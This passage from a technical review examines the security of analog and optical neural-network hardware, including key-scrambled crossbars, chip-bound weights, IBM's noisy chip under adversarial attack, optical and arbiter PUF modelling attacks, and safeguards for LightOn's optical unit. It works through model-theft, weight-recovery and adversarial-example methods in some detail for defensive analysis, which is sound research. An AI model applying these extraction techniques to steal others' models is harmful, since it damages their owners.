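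Huang and colleagues tested a similar scramble with a trained network. They shuffled the channels between two layers and used a small additional memory array to reorder one layer's outputs to match the next layer's weights. The key is in ordinary volatile memory, so it disappears when the power goes off, and an authorised user has to load it again. In the simulated design, the extra array takes about 23% more area than the 128 × 128 weight array it serves, but it is about 100 times faster, so several weight arrays can share it.

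With a random key, scrambling a single layer cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 92% to below 20%. The researchers also calculated how likely a random key is to be partly right. Their upper limit on the probability of matching n positions simplifies to

1 / n!

For 64 of 128 positions, this is less than one in 10⁸⁹, so random guessing is hopeless.

But the same tests suggest a better attack. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rises as more positions match, and that a key with half its positions right leaves accuracy too high to be secure. An attacker who can load trial keys and has some labelled images could start with a random key, swap two positions, and keep the swap if accuracy improves. With 128 positions, there are only 8,128 possible swaps. Progress might be slow at first, when almost every position is wrong, but the attacker wouldn't have to guess half the key at once. The paper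 tests random keys but doesn't try this kind of search.

*A TRAP for SAT* (2025) says that satisfiability attacks, which solve for a secret key with logic instead of guessing it, have largely defeated schemes that lock a digital circuit with a key. These attacks work on logic gates, so they don't apply directly to analog currents, but they show that a large number of possible keys is poor evidence of security if an attacker can rule out many keys at once.

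### Tying the weights to one chip

Other schemes use fabrication differences, so that the weights work properly only on the chip the owner prepared them for. Huang and colleagues use errors in the converters, which compare the column current with a series of reference levels. Small differences between transistors shift these levels by an amount fixed for each chip. Larger transistors would reduce the shifts, but the owner keeps the shifts large enough to serve as a defence.

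The owner runs the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images through the finished chip, calculates the weight changes in software, and writes the new weights back. After one or two rounds, the network adapts to the chip's particular errors. In simulation, accuracy recovered to about 91%. The same weights reached only 40% to 70% accuracy when copied to other simulated chips.

This doesn't hide the weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could still sell them as software, although the weights may not perform well without the converter errors they were trained for. A thief with labelled images could also repeat the owner's procedure on the new chip. The stolen weights are a good starting point, since the owner began with weights trained for an ideal chip and needed only one or two rounds. The reported tests cover only thieves who copy the weights and do nothing more.

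*Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the risk that resistive memory retains its contents. As the title indicates, the work aims to protect users' data as well as the model.

A design from South Korea comes closer to LightOn's idea. In *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory*, Park, Koo and colleagues (2026) erase commercial flash memory only weakly, which leaves a pattern of conductances that differs from chip to chip. They use this pattern as a fixed layer and train the network around it with the forward-forward algorithm, which doesn't require backpropagation. They claim the result resists both copying of the model and reconstruction of private data from it.

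A flash-memory layer that outputs ordinary weighted sums offers less protection than an OPU against an attacker with device access, because the attacker can recover its weights with least squares instead of phase retrieval. As with the OPU, a thief who has only the digital weights might be able to substitute other random values for the hidden ones and retrain the surrounding layers.

### IBM's experiment with a phase-change chip

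Analog chips could also resist adversarial examples because they are noisy. Lammie and colleagues cite earlier simulation studies, including *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks* (Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2020), in which attacks designed without knowledge of the analog hardware became less effective on it. They describe their own experiment as the first to test the idea on a real chip of this kind.

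Their chip has 64 tiles and room for about 4.2 million weights. They trained a small residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts between layers) on CIFAR-10, then trained it further with random noise added to the weights so that it would tolerate imperfect hardware. They tested the network on five platforms:

| Platform | Network | Where the attacker prepared the images |
|---|---|---|
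| Original | Exact weights in software | Same platform |
| Retrained | Exact weights after training with noise | Same platform |
| Digital accelerator | Simulated, with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations | Same platform |
| Chip model | Simulation of the IBM chip, including its noise | Same platform |
| Real chip | Weights stored as conductances | Chip model |

They used PGD, Square and OnePixel, which changes a single pixel and doesn't need gradients. For each attack, they varied the number of steps and the size of the change together. They inspected altered images by hand to make sure a person would still give them the original label.

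On the real chip, the network classified 84.31% of unaltered images correctly, 4.11 percentage points less than the original network. To compare robustness, the researchers took the images each platform classified correctly before the attack and measured how many the attacker could make it misclassify. This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it leaves out images the chip misclassified because of noise alone. An owner has to weigh the extra robustness against those additional mistakes.

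The original network was the least robust. Training with noise made it more robust, and the digital accelerator was more robust still. The real chip was the most robust against all three attacks. Since the first improvement came from training, an owner can get it on ordinary digital hardware. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a similar effect, even when the designers had only limited knowledge of the imperfections that would later affect the network.

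The comparison slightly favours the real chip, because its attacker prepared the images on a model of the chip. The model matched the chip's behaviour well but couldn't reproduce that device's exact writing errors.

### Which kinds of noise mattered

To find the cause, Lammie and colleagues simulated one source of noise at a time. The noise either changed with every multiplication or stayed fixed, and it affected either the crossbar's weights or its outputs. They adjusted the strength of the noise in each of these four cases so that accuracy fell by the same amount.

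Output noise protected better against PGD than weight noise did. A suggested explanation is that the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise has the same strength for every input. The attack was equally successful whether the noise was fresh or fixed. The complete chip was more robust than a simulated chip with only weight noise, but less robust than one with only output noise.

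Fresh and fixed noise affect an attack in the same way if the attacker has measured neither, because both are random differences between the network used to prepare the attack and the network that receives it. The distinction matters only when the attacker takes measurements, which can reveal a fixed deviation but not a fluctuation that hasn't happened yet.

### Attacking with the chip in the loop

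The researchers then gave the attacker full access to the chip and repeated PGD and OnePixel on 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. For PGD, the attack worked as follows:

1. Estimate the effective weights of every tile by least squares, using 2,000 multiplications per tile.
2. Run the image through the chip and record the inputs to each layer and the final outputs.
3. Build a digital copy of the network with the estimated weights and the recorded values.
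4. Calculate the gradient in this copy, using smooth substitutes for steps without a usable slope, as in BPDA.
5. Change the image slightly and return to step 2.

These attacks fooled the chip more often than images prepared on the chip model did, so some of the robustness in the earlier test came from the attacker not knowing this particular device. The chip was still more robust to these attacks than the digital accelerator was to attacks prepared on the accelerator itself.

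The researchers emphasise that the attack is difficult in practice because it requires detailed knowledge of the circuits, and an attacker who can't reach the right wires may have to work from indirect signals. Each step depends on the previous one, so the attack is slow and the conductances can drift before it finishes. The attacker can correct for this drift by estimating the weights again.

The fixed deviations do give the defender a lasting benefit. Images prepared for one chip are less effective on others, so an attacker who wants the full effect on thousands of devices has to measure each one separately. With identical digital chips, one successful attack works on all of them.

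Lammie and colleagues also simulated RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times too large for the chip. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Attacks were again less successful against the simulated analog chip, but this experiment did not include a hardware test or an attacker with access to a physical device.

### How averaging separates fresh noise from fixed deviations

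Fresh noise makes each gradient the attacker calculates slightly different, and some of its signs wrong. The attacker can repeat the calculation for the same image and average the results. The random part shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Suppose that the true value of one gradient entry is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3:

| Runs averaged | Remaining noise | Chance of the correct sign |
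|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 63% |
| 9 | 1 | 84% |
| 100 | 0.3 | 99.96% |

Athalye and colleagues used this kind of averaging against defences that relied on randomness. It doesn't help if the attacker's weights are off by a fixed amount, because every run repeats the same error. The attacker has to measure that deviation instead, for instance by least squares.

Running the two remedies separately shows where a chip's robustness comes from:

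| Source of robustness | Attacker averages many runs | Attacker measures the effective weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise disturbs the gradients | Robustness falls | Little change |
| The attacker doesn't know the fixed deviations | Little change | Robustness falls |
| The network itself is harder to fool | Little change | Little change |

The IBM attack measures the effective weights, so the attacker's ignorance of fixed deviations can explain only a little of the remaining robustness. But in the procedure Lammie and colleagues describe, each step uses a single pass through the chip. A stronger test would average many passes at every step, adding passes until more averaging no longer helped. It would also spread the passes out in time, because slow fluctuations hardly change between consecutive passes.

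Quantum computing researchers face the same problem because their machines are also noisy. *Decoupling the Dual Impact of NISQ Noise on Quantum Adversarial Robustness* sets out a protocol for preparing attacks on a noiseless classifier, testing them with and without noise, and then checking whether noise-aware attacks regain the effectiveness that the simpler ones lost. A crossbar study could make the same comparison, with averaging as the noise-aware attack.

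Fresh noise also affects the chip's final answer, and averaging the gradients doesn't remove that effect. The chip may misclassify an attacker's image near the boundary between two classes on one run and classify it correctly on the next. This is a weak defence if the attacker can submit the image repeatedly and needs only one success. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the noise is independent, at least one of three attempts succeeds 78% of the time. The attacker can also move the image further across the boundary, within the limit on how much it may be changed.

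The owner could also average several runs, which would make the answers more accurate and consistent but remove some of the noise that hinders an attacker. Similarly, Lammie and colleagues expect the natural robustness of these chips to decrease as manufacturers make them more precise, and suggest that designers could deliberately add noise to the outputs. A digital chip with a random number generator could also add noise this way.

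## What unclonable devices show about secrets made by fabrication

The fixed deviations that make every analog chip slightly different can also identify the chip. A physical unclonable function (PUF) is a device built to do this. It takes an input, called a challenge, and returns a response that depends on irregularities from its fabrication. Researchers have attacked PUFs with machine learning since 2004, so there is much more evidence about how well such secrets withstand attack in PUFs than in neural network layers.

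### Authentication by challenge and response

*Machine Learning Resistant Amorphous Silicon Physically Unclonable Functions (PUFs)* (Kilic, MacFarlane and colleagues, 2024) divides the use of a PUF into two phases. During enrolment, the manufacturer sends the device many challenges and stores the responses. Later, to check that the device is genuine, someone sends it some of the same challenges and compares the new responses with the stored ones. Each challenge should be used only once, because an eavesdropper could replay the response.

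Pappu and co-authors presented the first optical PUF in 2002. *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions* (Lachner, 2023) describes it as a piece of clear epoxy, 10 mm wide and 2.54 mm thick, containing randomly placed glass spheres about half a millimetre across. The challenge is the position and angle of a laser beam. A camera records the resulting speckle, and software converts the image into a string of bits that is less sensitive to small measurement errors.

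The mismatch between two responses is the share of bits that differ. It is about 50% for unrelated responses and would be zero for repeated readings if there were no noise. Pappu and co-authors treated two responses as the same if the mismatch was below 41%. They estimated that their device had about 24 billion challenges with unrelated responses.

### Unclonable, unpredictable and unreadable

The word "unclonable" can suggest three different properties:

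- Nobody can build a second device that gives the same responses.
- Nobody can write a program that predicts the responses.
- Nobody can read the device's internal values, such as the positions of the glass spheres.

In *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010) require what they call a strong PUF to be physically unclonable and unpredictable. It must also accept so many challenges that nobody could record all the responses within days or weeks, even with free access to the device.

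A neural network's secrecy depends on unpredictability. A thief who wants to replace an analog layer with software needs a program that gives the same outputs, not a second piece of scattering material. Nobody could arrange millions of paint particles as they are in LightOn's device, but numerical interferometry can still produce a matrix that predicts the camera's readings.

### Learning to predict an electronic PUF

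The arbiter PUF is a simple example of a device that is hard to copy physically but easy to predict. Two electrical signals race through a chain of stages. At each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. A circuit at the end outputs a one or a zero depending on which signal arrives first. Fabrication gives every path a slightly different delay, so the same challenge can produce different outputs on different chips.

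In the standard model, the difference in arrival times is a weighted sum:

Δ = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₖΦₖ + wₖ₊₁

Here k is the number of stages, and the weights w depend on the chip's delays. The attacker can calculate each stage's Φ by counting the ones in the challenge from that stage to the end. Φ is +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. For the challenge 010, the values of Φ are −1, −1 and +1, so Δ = −w₁ − w₂ + w₃ + w₄. The response is the sign of Δ.

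Finding weights that give the right signs is a standard classification problem. Rührmair and colleagues solved it on simulated devices with logistic regression, one of the simplest machine-learning methods. The table shows how many challenge-response pairs they needed to reach each level of accuracy.

| Stages | 95% correct | 99% correct | 99.9% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 640 | 2,555 | 18,050 |
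| 128 | 1,350 | 5,570 | 39,200 |

Training never took more than about two seconds on an ordinary computer. Even 95% is enough for an impostor, because a real 64-stage device is only about that consistent when its temperature and supply voltage vary. The researchers summarise the growth with a formula, in which ε is the share of wrong predictions:

pairs ≈ 0.5(k + 1)/ε

Doubling the number of stages therefore roughly doubles the attacker's work, just as doubling an OPU's inputs roughly doubles the exposures needed to recover its matrix.

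The attack doesn't reveal the chip's internal values. In this model, a 64-stage device has 128 delay values, two per stage, but its responses depend on only 65 combinations of them. Someone who knew the values of all 65 combinations could predict every response, but couldn't work out the individual delays or build a copy of the chip.

Real chips are also vulnerable. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports that 500 challenge-response pairs from a manufactured 64-stage device were enough for a model with 90% accuracy. In 2013, Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues extended their earlier work to data from silicon chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*.

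### Making prediction harder

One countermeasure sends the same challenge to several arbiter chains and reveals only whether an odd or even number of them output a one. This operation is called XOR. Rührmair and colleagues report these requirements for 99% accuracy:

| Chains | Pairs, 64 stages | Training time | Pairs, 128 stages | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds | 5,570 | 0.51 seconds |
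| 4 | 12,000 | 3.7 minutes | 24,000 | 2.9 hours |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2.1 hours | 500,000 | 16.6 hours |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours | No result | No result |

The minimum number of pairs still grows only in proportion to the total number of stages, but finding the weights becomes difficult because the search often settles on a wrong answer and must restart. With l chains, the expected number of restarts grows roughly as (k + 1)ˡ/l! divided by the number of pairs. An attacker can therefore reduce the computation by collecting more pairs, as the researchers did.

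Extra chains also make the device less reliable. If each chain independently gives the wrong bit 5% of the time, the combined bit from six chains is wrong 23% of the time. The researchers suggest longer chains instead, since these make the search harder with little effect on reliability.

Unreliable responses can even help an attacker. A response that changes between repeated readings probably comes from a near tie, where Δ is close to zero. *The Gap Between Promise and Reality* (Becker, 2015) presents an attack that uses reliability this way, and another attack on a commercial radio tag that contained a PUF.

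Rührmair and colleagues also warn against judging security by the number of hidden random values. Eight chains of 256 stages contain about as many random values as one chain of 2,048. By their formula, an attacker would need about 100,000 pairs to predict the single chain with 99% accuracy, while the attacks they tested were far from able to predict the eight-chain version. The difference comes from how the circuit combines its random values. LightOn's argument relies mainly on the number of values in the matrix, although an attacker can recover the rows one at a time.

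### Two optical PUFs with very different security

In *Optical PUFs Reloaded*, Rührmair, Hilgers and colleagues built two kinds of optical PUF in 2013. One, like Pappu's, used a movable token and a laser beam. They recorded 100,000 speckle images from each of three tokens and tried to predict single bits with a standard learning method. Its predictions were no better than guessing, and their other approaches also failed.

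They argue that an exact simulation is impractical because, in principle, up to 100 billion small regions of the token could affect the scattering. The beam also lights up mainly one part of the token at a time, so responses from one position reveal little about the material elsewhere. They consider recording every response the most practical attack, which would take about 750 years for Pappu's device at one challenge per second.

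The other device had no moving parts. A laser illuminated a grid of pixels that could each be switched on or off, and the light passed through a fixed scattering material to a camera. With k pixels there are 2ᵏ challenges, so even 49 pixels allow over 20,000 times as many as Pappu's device. But machine learning could predict the camera images if the scattering was linear and the attacker had the raw images to learn from.

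The difference is in how the challenges reach the material. Moving the beam introduces light that the attacker has not measured. Switching pixels on and off only recombines the same k light sources, whose fields add up in a linear material. An OPU layer works like the pixel-based device, which machine learning could predict. The failure of attacks on Pappu's PUF is therefore not evidence that an OPU is secure, although both depend on light scattered by a disordered material.

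### How many pairs a linear optical PUF needs

Lachner attacked data from a real optical PUF, using 1,800 pairs for training and 200 for testing. On this device, a mismatch below 31% counted as a match. Ordinary linear regression achieved an average mismatch of 20.8%, and a neural network achieved 14.9%. Every prediction from both methods counted as a match, so both attacks succeeded.

He also simulated devices with 49 and 169 pixels, which shows how the requirements grow with the number of pixels. As in an OPU, each camera reading is a weighted sum of products of input bits, and linear regression can estimate the weights. A device with n pixels has n(n + 1)/2 of these products.

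| | 49 pixels | 169 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Products per camera pixel | 1,225 | 14,365 |
| Regression mismatch, 1,000 pairs | 18.1% | 19.1% |
| Regression mismatch, 10,000 pairs | 7.5% | 15.3% |
| Neural network mismatch, 1,000 pairs | 2.6% | 4.6% |
| Neural network mismatch, 10,000 pairs | 1.7% | 1.5% |

Ten times as much data helped the regression much more on the smaller device, probably because 10,000 pairs exceed that device's 1,225 unknown weights but not the larger device's 14,365. The neural network did well with far fewer pairs than the larger device has products, which is possible because the weights of the products all come from one complex number per input.

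Kilic and colleagues explain that a more complicated scattering material doesn't help, because the attacker only needs to predict what happens to patterns the transmitter can produce, even if light has a huge number of possible paths through the material. If the transmitter has 512 independent inputs, 512 independent measurements of a linear system are enough in the ideal case. Noise raises that number, as does a camera that records only intensity. The team calls the effect "linear collapse" and points out that imaging researchers routinely solve the same problem to see through scattering materials.

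### What nonlinear scattering adds

In a nonlinear material, the response to two light sources together differs from the sum of their separate fields. Kilic and colleagues built a PUF around a small cavity of amorphous silicon, in which strong light changes the refractive index and therefore its own path. The cavity's shape turns small changes like these into large changes in the output. Each challenge is a laser pulse carrying 336 bits, and each response is 127 measurements of 14 bits each.

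This greatly increases the number of terms an attacker may have to learn, since 336 bits form about 56,000 pairs but 6.3 million groups of three. Learning a field that depends on groups of three would therefore take far more data than learning a linear one, unless the attacker found a more compact description of the cavity.

The researchers trained several kinds of model on about 180,000 pairs. Linear regression learned most of the linear part of the response from the first few thousand pairs and improved little after that. It predicted the most significant bit of each measurement very well, but its predictions for the following bits were clearly distinguishable from the device's output. A deep neural network did better because it learned some of the nonlinear behaviour, but it still didn't match the device.

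Stronger pulses widened the gap between the predictions and the real responses, partly because they increased the nonlinearity. But they also made the device's responses more repeatable. The result is good evidence that the device resists attacks using the models the researchers tried. It doesn't rule out an attack with more data or a physical model of the cavity.

The result is also less reassuring for a neural network than for authentication. An impostor has to reproduce the less significant bits if the verifier checks them, but someone copying a layer may only need the approximate size of each output, which the models predicted best.

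### Keeping the responses secret

A PUF can also hide its raw responses. Rührmair and colleagues describe controlled PUFs, in which a surrounding circuit restricts the challenges and passes the responses through a cryptographic hash. The output of a secure hash looks random and can't practically be reversed, so an attacker who sees only that output can't model the PUF. An attacker who taps the signals before the hash can still collect raw challenge-response pairs.

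A weak PUF has very few challenges, sometimes only one, and uses the response internally as a cryptographic key. An attacker has too few responses to train a model of the PUF, but might still read the key by probing the chip. Memory-chip designers derive keys from fabrication differences in this way.

Neither method suits the output of an analog layer that feeds an ordinary digital one. Changing one bit of a hash's input changes about half the bits of its output, so the next layer would receive almost no information about how similar two inputs were. The hash also requires the noisy readings to be corrected until they are identical every time.

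### Testing one photonic processor against another

Programmable photonic chips can be identified using the same components that process signals. In *Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint*, Arnal Martínez, Martínez-Carrasco Romero and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial silicon processors of the same design. Each has a mesh of 72 tunable units that split and recombine light. A challenge specifies where the light enters and how much phase shift the units apply. The power is measured at 27 outputs, and each bit of the response records which of two outputs is brighter.

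Fabrication adds an unknown phase shift to every unit. The researchers measured these shifts on both chips and found an average difference of 0.53 radians between corresponding units. The average would have been about 1.57 radians if the shifts were unrelated, so the chips were more alike than chance would explain.

They then tried to make one chip imitate the other by adding the measured phase differences to its settings. Across 100 random challenges, the average mismatch fell from 44.5% to 29.1%, still about ten times the mismatch between repeated responses from a single chip. The phase differences therefore explain only about a third of the mismatch. The researchers attribute the rest to differences in how the chips split, lose and detect light.

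This test of physical imitation shows that an attacker with a sister chip can't reproduce the target by correcting its phases alone, but the researchers don't report any attack with a learned model. In software, an attacker could also adjust the splitting ratios, losses and detector responses, which they can't freely change on the sister chip. If each unit needed about four numbers, the whole mesh would have roughly 300 unknowns, and every challenge supplies 27 power readings. The number of unknowns alone is therefore no obstacle, though the search could still be difficult because light can circulate through the mesh in loops.

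The 29.1% figure is also weak evidence of how well the sister chip could replace the original in computation. When two outputs are almost equally bright, a tiny difference can flip the bit, while a large error may leave it unchanged. To judge the substitute for a network that uses the power readings themselves, one would have to compare those readings.

The researchers later measured the outputs at 168 wavelengths, which gave 1,107 bits per challenge. The two chips' responses then differed by 50.0% on average, compared with 4.9% for repeated readings on one chip. The longer responses make the chips easier to tell apart but also give an attacker more data from each challenge.

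### One chip as both accelerator and PUF

*Reconfigurable Integrated Photonic Chips as Dual-Purpose Neuromorphic Accelerators and Physical Unclonable Functions* (Sarantoglou, Da Ros and colleagues, 2025) uses the same type of processor to correct a signal distorted by 25 km of optical fibre. The chip filters the light, and a small digital layer learns weights that recover the transmitted data. The best weights depend on the chip's hidden phase shifts, so the researchers convert those weights into a 256-bit identification key.

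With three filters and 3-bit weights, the system would accept a wrong key or reject a right one with an estimated probability of about 2 in 10 million. This estimate is based on different phase settings rather than separate chips, and no modelling attack was tested.

Using trained weights as the response that proves the chip's identity is also a problem because the digital layer needs those weights while it runs, so an intruder on the host could copy them from memory. If the conversion method is public, the intruder can then calculate the key without measuring the chip's phases, even if the phases remain secret.

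### Why a computing layer is easier to model

A PUF used for authentication may only have to respond to a few challenges at each login, whereas a neural network layer has to produce an output every time the network processes an input. At the OPU's rate of 1,900 exposures per second, an intruder with device access could collect in about one second as many pairs as Lachner used for training. Collecting the 180,000 pairs from the silicon cavity experiment would take about a minute and a half.

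Each answer from a computing layer also contains more information than one from an arbiter PUF, which returns only the sign of Δ. An attacker needs 640 challenge-response pairs to predict a 64-stage PUF with 95% accuracy. If the device returned Δ itself without noise, 65 suitable challenges would reveal all the weights exactly. An OPU layer in LightOn's tests returned 8,000 brightness values per exposure.

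Designers of optical networks often want an accurate model of their own hardware. *In situ fine-tuning of in silico trained Optical Neural Networks* (Kosmella, Stabile and Sanders, 2025) describes the common practice of training a digital simulation and transferring the weights to the device. An OPU's owner doesn't need such a model, but an attacker can still fit one to the layer's inputs and outputs.

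A layer also has to preserve some of the similarity between inputs, or the classifier can't apply what it learned from one picture of a dog to another. PUF designers instead want similar challenges to produce very different responses, so that an attacker can't guess one response from others. Kilic and colleagues chose a chaotic cavity for this reason. An owner could train a network around a moderately nonlinear layer, as with an OPU, but a layer as erratic as a good PUF would remove the regularities that the network needs to learn.

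## Safeguards around the layer

At the sizes LightOn tested, anyone with device access can measure the optical layer within seconds, so its owner needs other safeguards. The owner can replace the matrix, block access to the device or make its outputs less useful to an attacker.

### Replacing the matrix before an attacker recovers it

Cappelli and colleagues suggest regularly changing the laser's wavelength to get a new matrix. This works only if recovering a matrix takes longer than fitting a classifier to it.

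An attacker can easily recover the hidden parameters of a layer with 512 inputs, using about 31,000 exposures. These take under two seconds at the 20,000 exposures per second that Gupta and colleagues report for the OPU, or 16 seconds at the 1,900 per second that *LightOn Optical Processing Unit* gives for the model on sale in 2021. By comparison, training the ROPUST classifier took about ten minutes.

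A larger layer takes longer to measure. The table shows how many inputs a layer must have for the exposures alone to take ten minutes, assuming that refitting still takes ten minutes and that the attacker has enough computers to process the readings as they arrive.

| Exposures per input | 1,900 exposures per second | 20,000 exposures per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19,000 inputs | 200,000 inputs |
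| 31 | 37,000 inputs | 390,000 inputs |
| 7 | 163,000 inputs | 1.7 million inputs |

The first two rows use the exposure counts from Gupta and colleagues' recovery method. The third comes from Matthès and colleagues, who recovered matrices with 1,568 and 2,304 inputs by displaying seven random on/off patterns per input and applying a phase retrieval algorithm. The last figure in that row is more than the OPU can accept.

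The device also slows down for very large layers, which helps the defender. Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* that the OPU runs at only 340 exposures per second at full resolution. At that rate, the 31 million exposures for a layer with a million inputs would take about 25 hours, compared with 4.5 hours at 1,900 per second.

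An attacker can start measuring as soon as the wavelength changes, and at the sizes in the table would finish just as the new classifier became ready. The owner needs ten times as many inputs, or 190,000 in the first case, to use each matrix for nine times as long as it takes to prepare. The digital layer before the OPU would then have about 97 million weights, so refitting would probably take more than ten minutes. A second OPU would let the owner prepare the next classifier somewhere the attacker can't reach.

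The owner can also refit faster by retraining only the final layer. Each image then always produces the same bits, so one exposure per image is enough. At 1,900 exposures per second, the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set take 26 seconds, and the final layer can then train on the stored readings. Exposing every image again on each of ten passes would take more than four minutes.

But an intruder on the host can copy those readings, just as during the original training. With 512 inputs, the intruder would have 98 readings for each unknown entry in a row of the matrix. Matthès and colleagues needed only seven, although their random patterns were more varied than bits from real images. The owner's refitting could therefore reveal the new matrix to the intruder.

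The owner could also switch between matrices they have already prepared for. In *Ensemble nonlinear optical learner by electrically tunable linear scattering*, Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier around a liquid-crystal film whose scattering changes with the applied voltage, and trained a separate final layer for each voltage. When they returned to a voltage about 20 hours later, the speckle pattern was over 98% similar to the earlier one by a standard measure of image similarity, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

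An owner could therefore change the scattering without refitting each time, but an attacker could also store a matrix for each setting. For an OPU with ten settings and 512 inputs, measuring all ten matrices would take less than three minutes at 1,900 exposures per second. An attacker who controls the host may also be able to choose the setting.

Changing the matrix does not affect a functional copy, which has its own random matrix or none. Adversarial examples that fooled the old network might also fool the new one, because refitting makes the new optical and final layers approximate the same function of the bits as before. Neither LightOn paper tests whether they do.

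If an attacker recovers the matrix in time, the network keeps working normally, so the owner may not notice. One possible sign is a large number of exposures that don't correspond to any image the network processed. The device itself should keep this count, because an intruder could alter a log on the host.

### Sealing the digital layers and the optics together

LightOn sold the OPU as a separate box connected to a host computer by an external cable, which carries both the bits and the camera readings. Sealing the system would mean putting the digital layers in the same box as the optics, so that images go in and only the network's answers come out. This would block the fast recovery methods, which need chosen bits and raw readings.

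The seal has to include every layer from the image onwards. Suppose that the convolutional layers stay on the host and the box contains only W₁, the optics and W₃. An intruder could then send any list of features to the box. If they have stolen W₁ and it is invertible, they can choose the weighted sums s they want and calculate

h = W₁⁻¹s

They can produce any pattern of bits by sending these features. W₃ also has to be inside the box, because otherwise the box would return all 8,000 camera readings.

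The box therefore needs a processor that can run the whole network, which makes it more expensive and harder to repair or update. A trusted execution environment (TEE) could protect the digital part, but it needs a secure connection to the optics. Zheng and colleagues run convolutions on an ordinary graphics processor outside the TEE, after adding a random mask m to the data x. The graphics processor computes the convolution of x + m, and the TEE subtracts the convolution of m, which it already knows.

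This trick doesn't work with an OPU, because

|U(x + m)|² = |Ux|² + |Um|² + 2 Re(conj(Ux) ⊙ Um)

where conj(Ux) is the complex conjugate of Ux. The last term depends on both x and m, so nobody can subtract it without knowing U or x. The mirrors also need inputs of zero or one, which x + m may not be. The TEE would have to send the real bits over an encrypted link that ends inside the optical box.

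The scattering material could help detect tampering. An owner could encrypt the digital layers with a key derived from the OPU's response to a few secret patterns, just as Arnal Martínez and colleagues propose deriving keys from their photonic chip. If someone replaced or moved the material, the response would change and the layers would no longer decrypt.

Such a check can only detect changes that affect the light it measures. With random settings, most of the light in Arnal Martínez and colleagues' chip left through outputs near the input, so many of the chip's irregularities hardly affected the response. Sending the light through the centre first increased the average information in a response from 1.95 to 3.48 bits, out of a possible 4.75. An OPU check would also miss someone who tapped the electrical connection to the camera. And it could lock out the owner if normal drift changed the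 key, so the owner would need a safely stored backup key.

### What queries can still make the layer compute

An attacker outside the seal still chooses which images to submit, including random noise and artificial patterns. The layer calculates |Ux|² for whatever bits the digital layers produce. An attacker who stole the digital layers before the owner sealed them can compute the bits in advance and adjust the 3,072 pixel values to get the bits they want.

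An attacker may be unable to produce some feature patterns. If the features come from a ReLU, they can't be negative, so a weighted sum with only positive weights never falls below zero and its bit never changes. Numerical interferometry would be especially difficult, because the attacker would have to produce a probe, an anchor and their exact difference thousands of times. The attacker also sees class scores instead of camera readings.

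Attackers with precise scores could still fit the optical and final layers as one function, which takes at least 131,000 queries for 512 inputs. An attacker who doesn't know the digital layers can train a student model on the network's answers or search for adversarial examples by trial and error. Sealing therefore protects the matrix much better than it protects the network's abilities. If someone gets around the seal without disturbing the optics, the owner may see no sign of it.

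### Coarser readings and added noise

Rounding the camera readings more coarsely makes accurate recovery slower. With b bits per reading, the rounding error in Gupta and colleagues' model is proportional to 1/(2ᵇ − 1). Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the error 17 times larger, so an attacker who wants the same accuracy needs about 290 times as many measurements. At 512 inputs and 1,900 exposures per second, the measurements would take about 78 minutes instead of 16 seconds, which is longer than refitting takes.

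This estimate assumes that rounding is the main source of error and that the attacker needs as much accuracy as before. An attacker who wants adversarial examples may need less. With 4 bits, the typical rounding error is about five brightness levels, roughly a tenth of an average reading of 55, so the attacker may still recover a rough matrix quickly.

The classifier also has to work with the coarser readings. Neither LightOn paper reports results for 4 bits, so the owner would have to measure the loss of accuracy at each setting.

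Random noise affects the owner more than an attacker who averages repeated readings, because the owner's network normally reads each image once. Matthès and colleagues tested averaging on an optical fibre that they used to multiply by a 16 × 16 matrix. Averaging ten readings raised the correlation between the measured and ideal outputs from 0.91 to over 0.99. It also raised their measure of how closely the fibre reproduced the whole matrix from 0.79 to 0.968, where 1 is perfect.

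If the owner made the noise about six times stronger, the attacker would need about 37 times as many readings, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. Recovering the 512-input layer would then take ten minutes instead of 16 seconds. The final layer combines thousands of outputs, so some of the added noise would cancel, but no one has published the accuracy of an OPU network at that noise level.

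Averaging identical exposures doesn't remove rounding error, because the same reading always rounds to the same value. The attacker has to vary the patterns or rely on the device's own noise to vary the readings. The device itself must round the readings and add the noise, since an intruder could bypass these steps if the host did them later. Repeated patterns in the device's log could reveal an attacker who is averaging.

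### Less detailed answers and query limits

Rounding the scores or returning only the label hinders equation solving more than it hinders training a student network. The original network's accuracy stays the same, but users lose information about its confidence.

A query limit slows copying without changing the answers. At 1,000 queries a day, for example, collecting 50,000 answers to train a student would take 50 days, and fitting the scores with 131,000 queries would take 131 days. Attacks with LightOn's allowance of 15,000 queries per image could need up to 15 days per image. Using ten accounts would cut these times to a tenth, so groups of accounts that send similar or unusually artificial images are a warning sign. The limit also restricts honest customers with large workloads and does not affect an intruder who can reach the OPU directly.

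Some services try to identify suspicious queries instead. Zhao and colleagues cite PRADA, which tries to detect model theft, and adaptive misinformation, which gives misleading answers to queries that look unlike normal data. These answers also reduce accuracy for honest users whose images look unusual.

### Drift

Drift makes both an attacker's estimate of the matrix and the owner's classifier outdated. *Optical Hyperdimensional Soft Sensing* (2024) describes a touch sensor that classifies speckle patterns. The sensor's accuracy fell to 32% sixteen days after training. Updating the stored reference patterns with 50 new samples, an eighth of the original number, restored accuracy to as much as 95%.

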